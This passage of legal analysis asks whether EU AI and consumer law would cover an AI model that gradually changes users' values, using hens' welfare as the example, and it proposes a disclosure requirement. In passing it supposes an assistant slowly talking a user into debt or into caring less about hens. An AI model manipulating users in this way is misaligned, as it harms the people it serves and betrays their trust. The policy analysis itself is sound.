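The harm condition is the hardest to meet. A user who has gradually become callous, and is content with that, has lost neither money nor health. Her callousness may harm hens, but the Act counts only harm to people. The preamble does mention harm that accumulates over time, in connection with exploiting vulnerabilities. This could help someone whom an assistant had slowly talked into debt, but not someone who had only come to care about different things.

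EU consumer law also prohibits unfair commercial practices, but its focus is what people buy. It could protect a shopper if a company misled her into paying extra for free-range eggs, but not if the company led her to care less about hens without changing what she bought.

Extending the ban to gradual value change would be risky. A law against slowly influencing what people care about would cover novelists, priests and animal charities unless it made exceptions for them. Courts would also have to decide which new values counted as harm, and the state's authority to do that is no clearer than the company's. Legislators could instead require companies to publish any instruction meant to affect users' values, and the results of tests for such effects. This requirement would apply equally to instructions about cages and instructions praising family farms, and courts would not have to decide how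 much hens' welfare matters.
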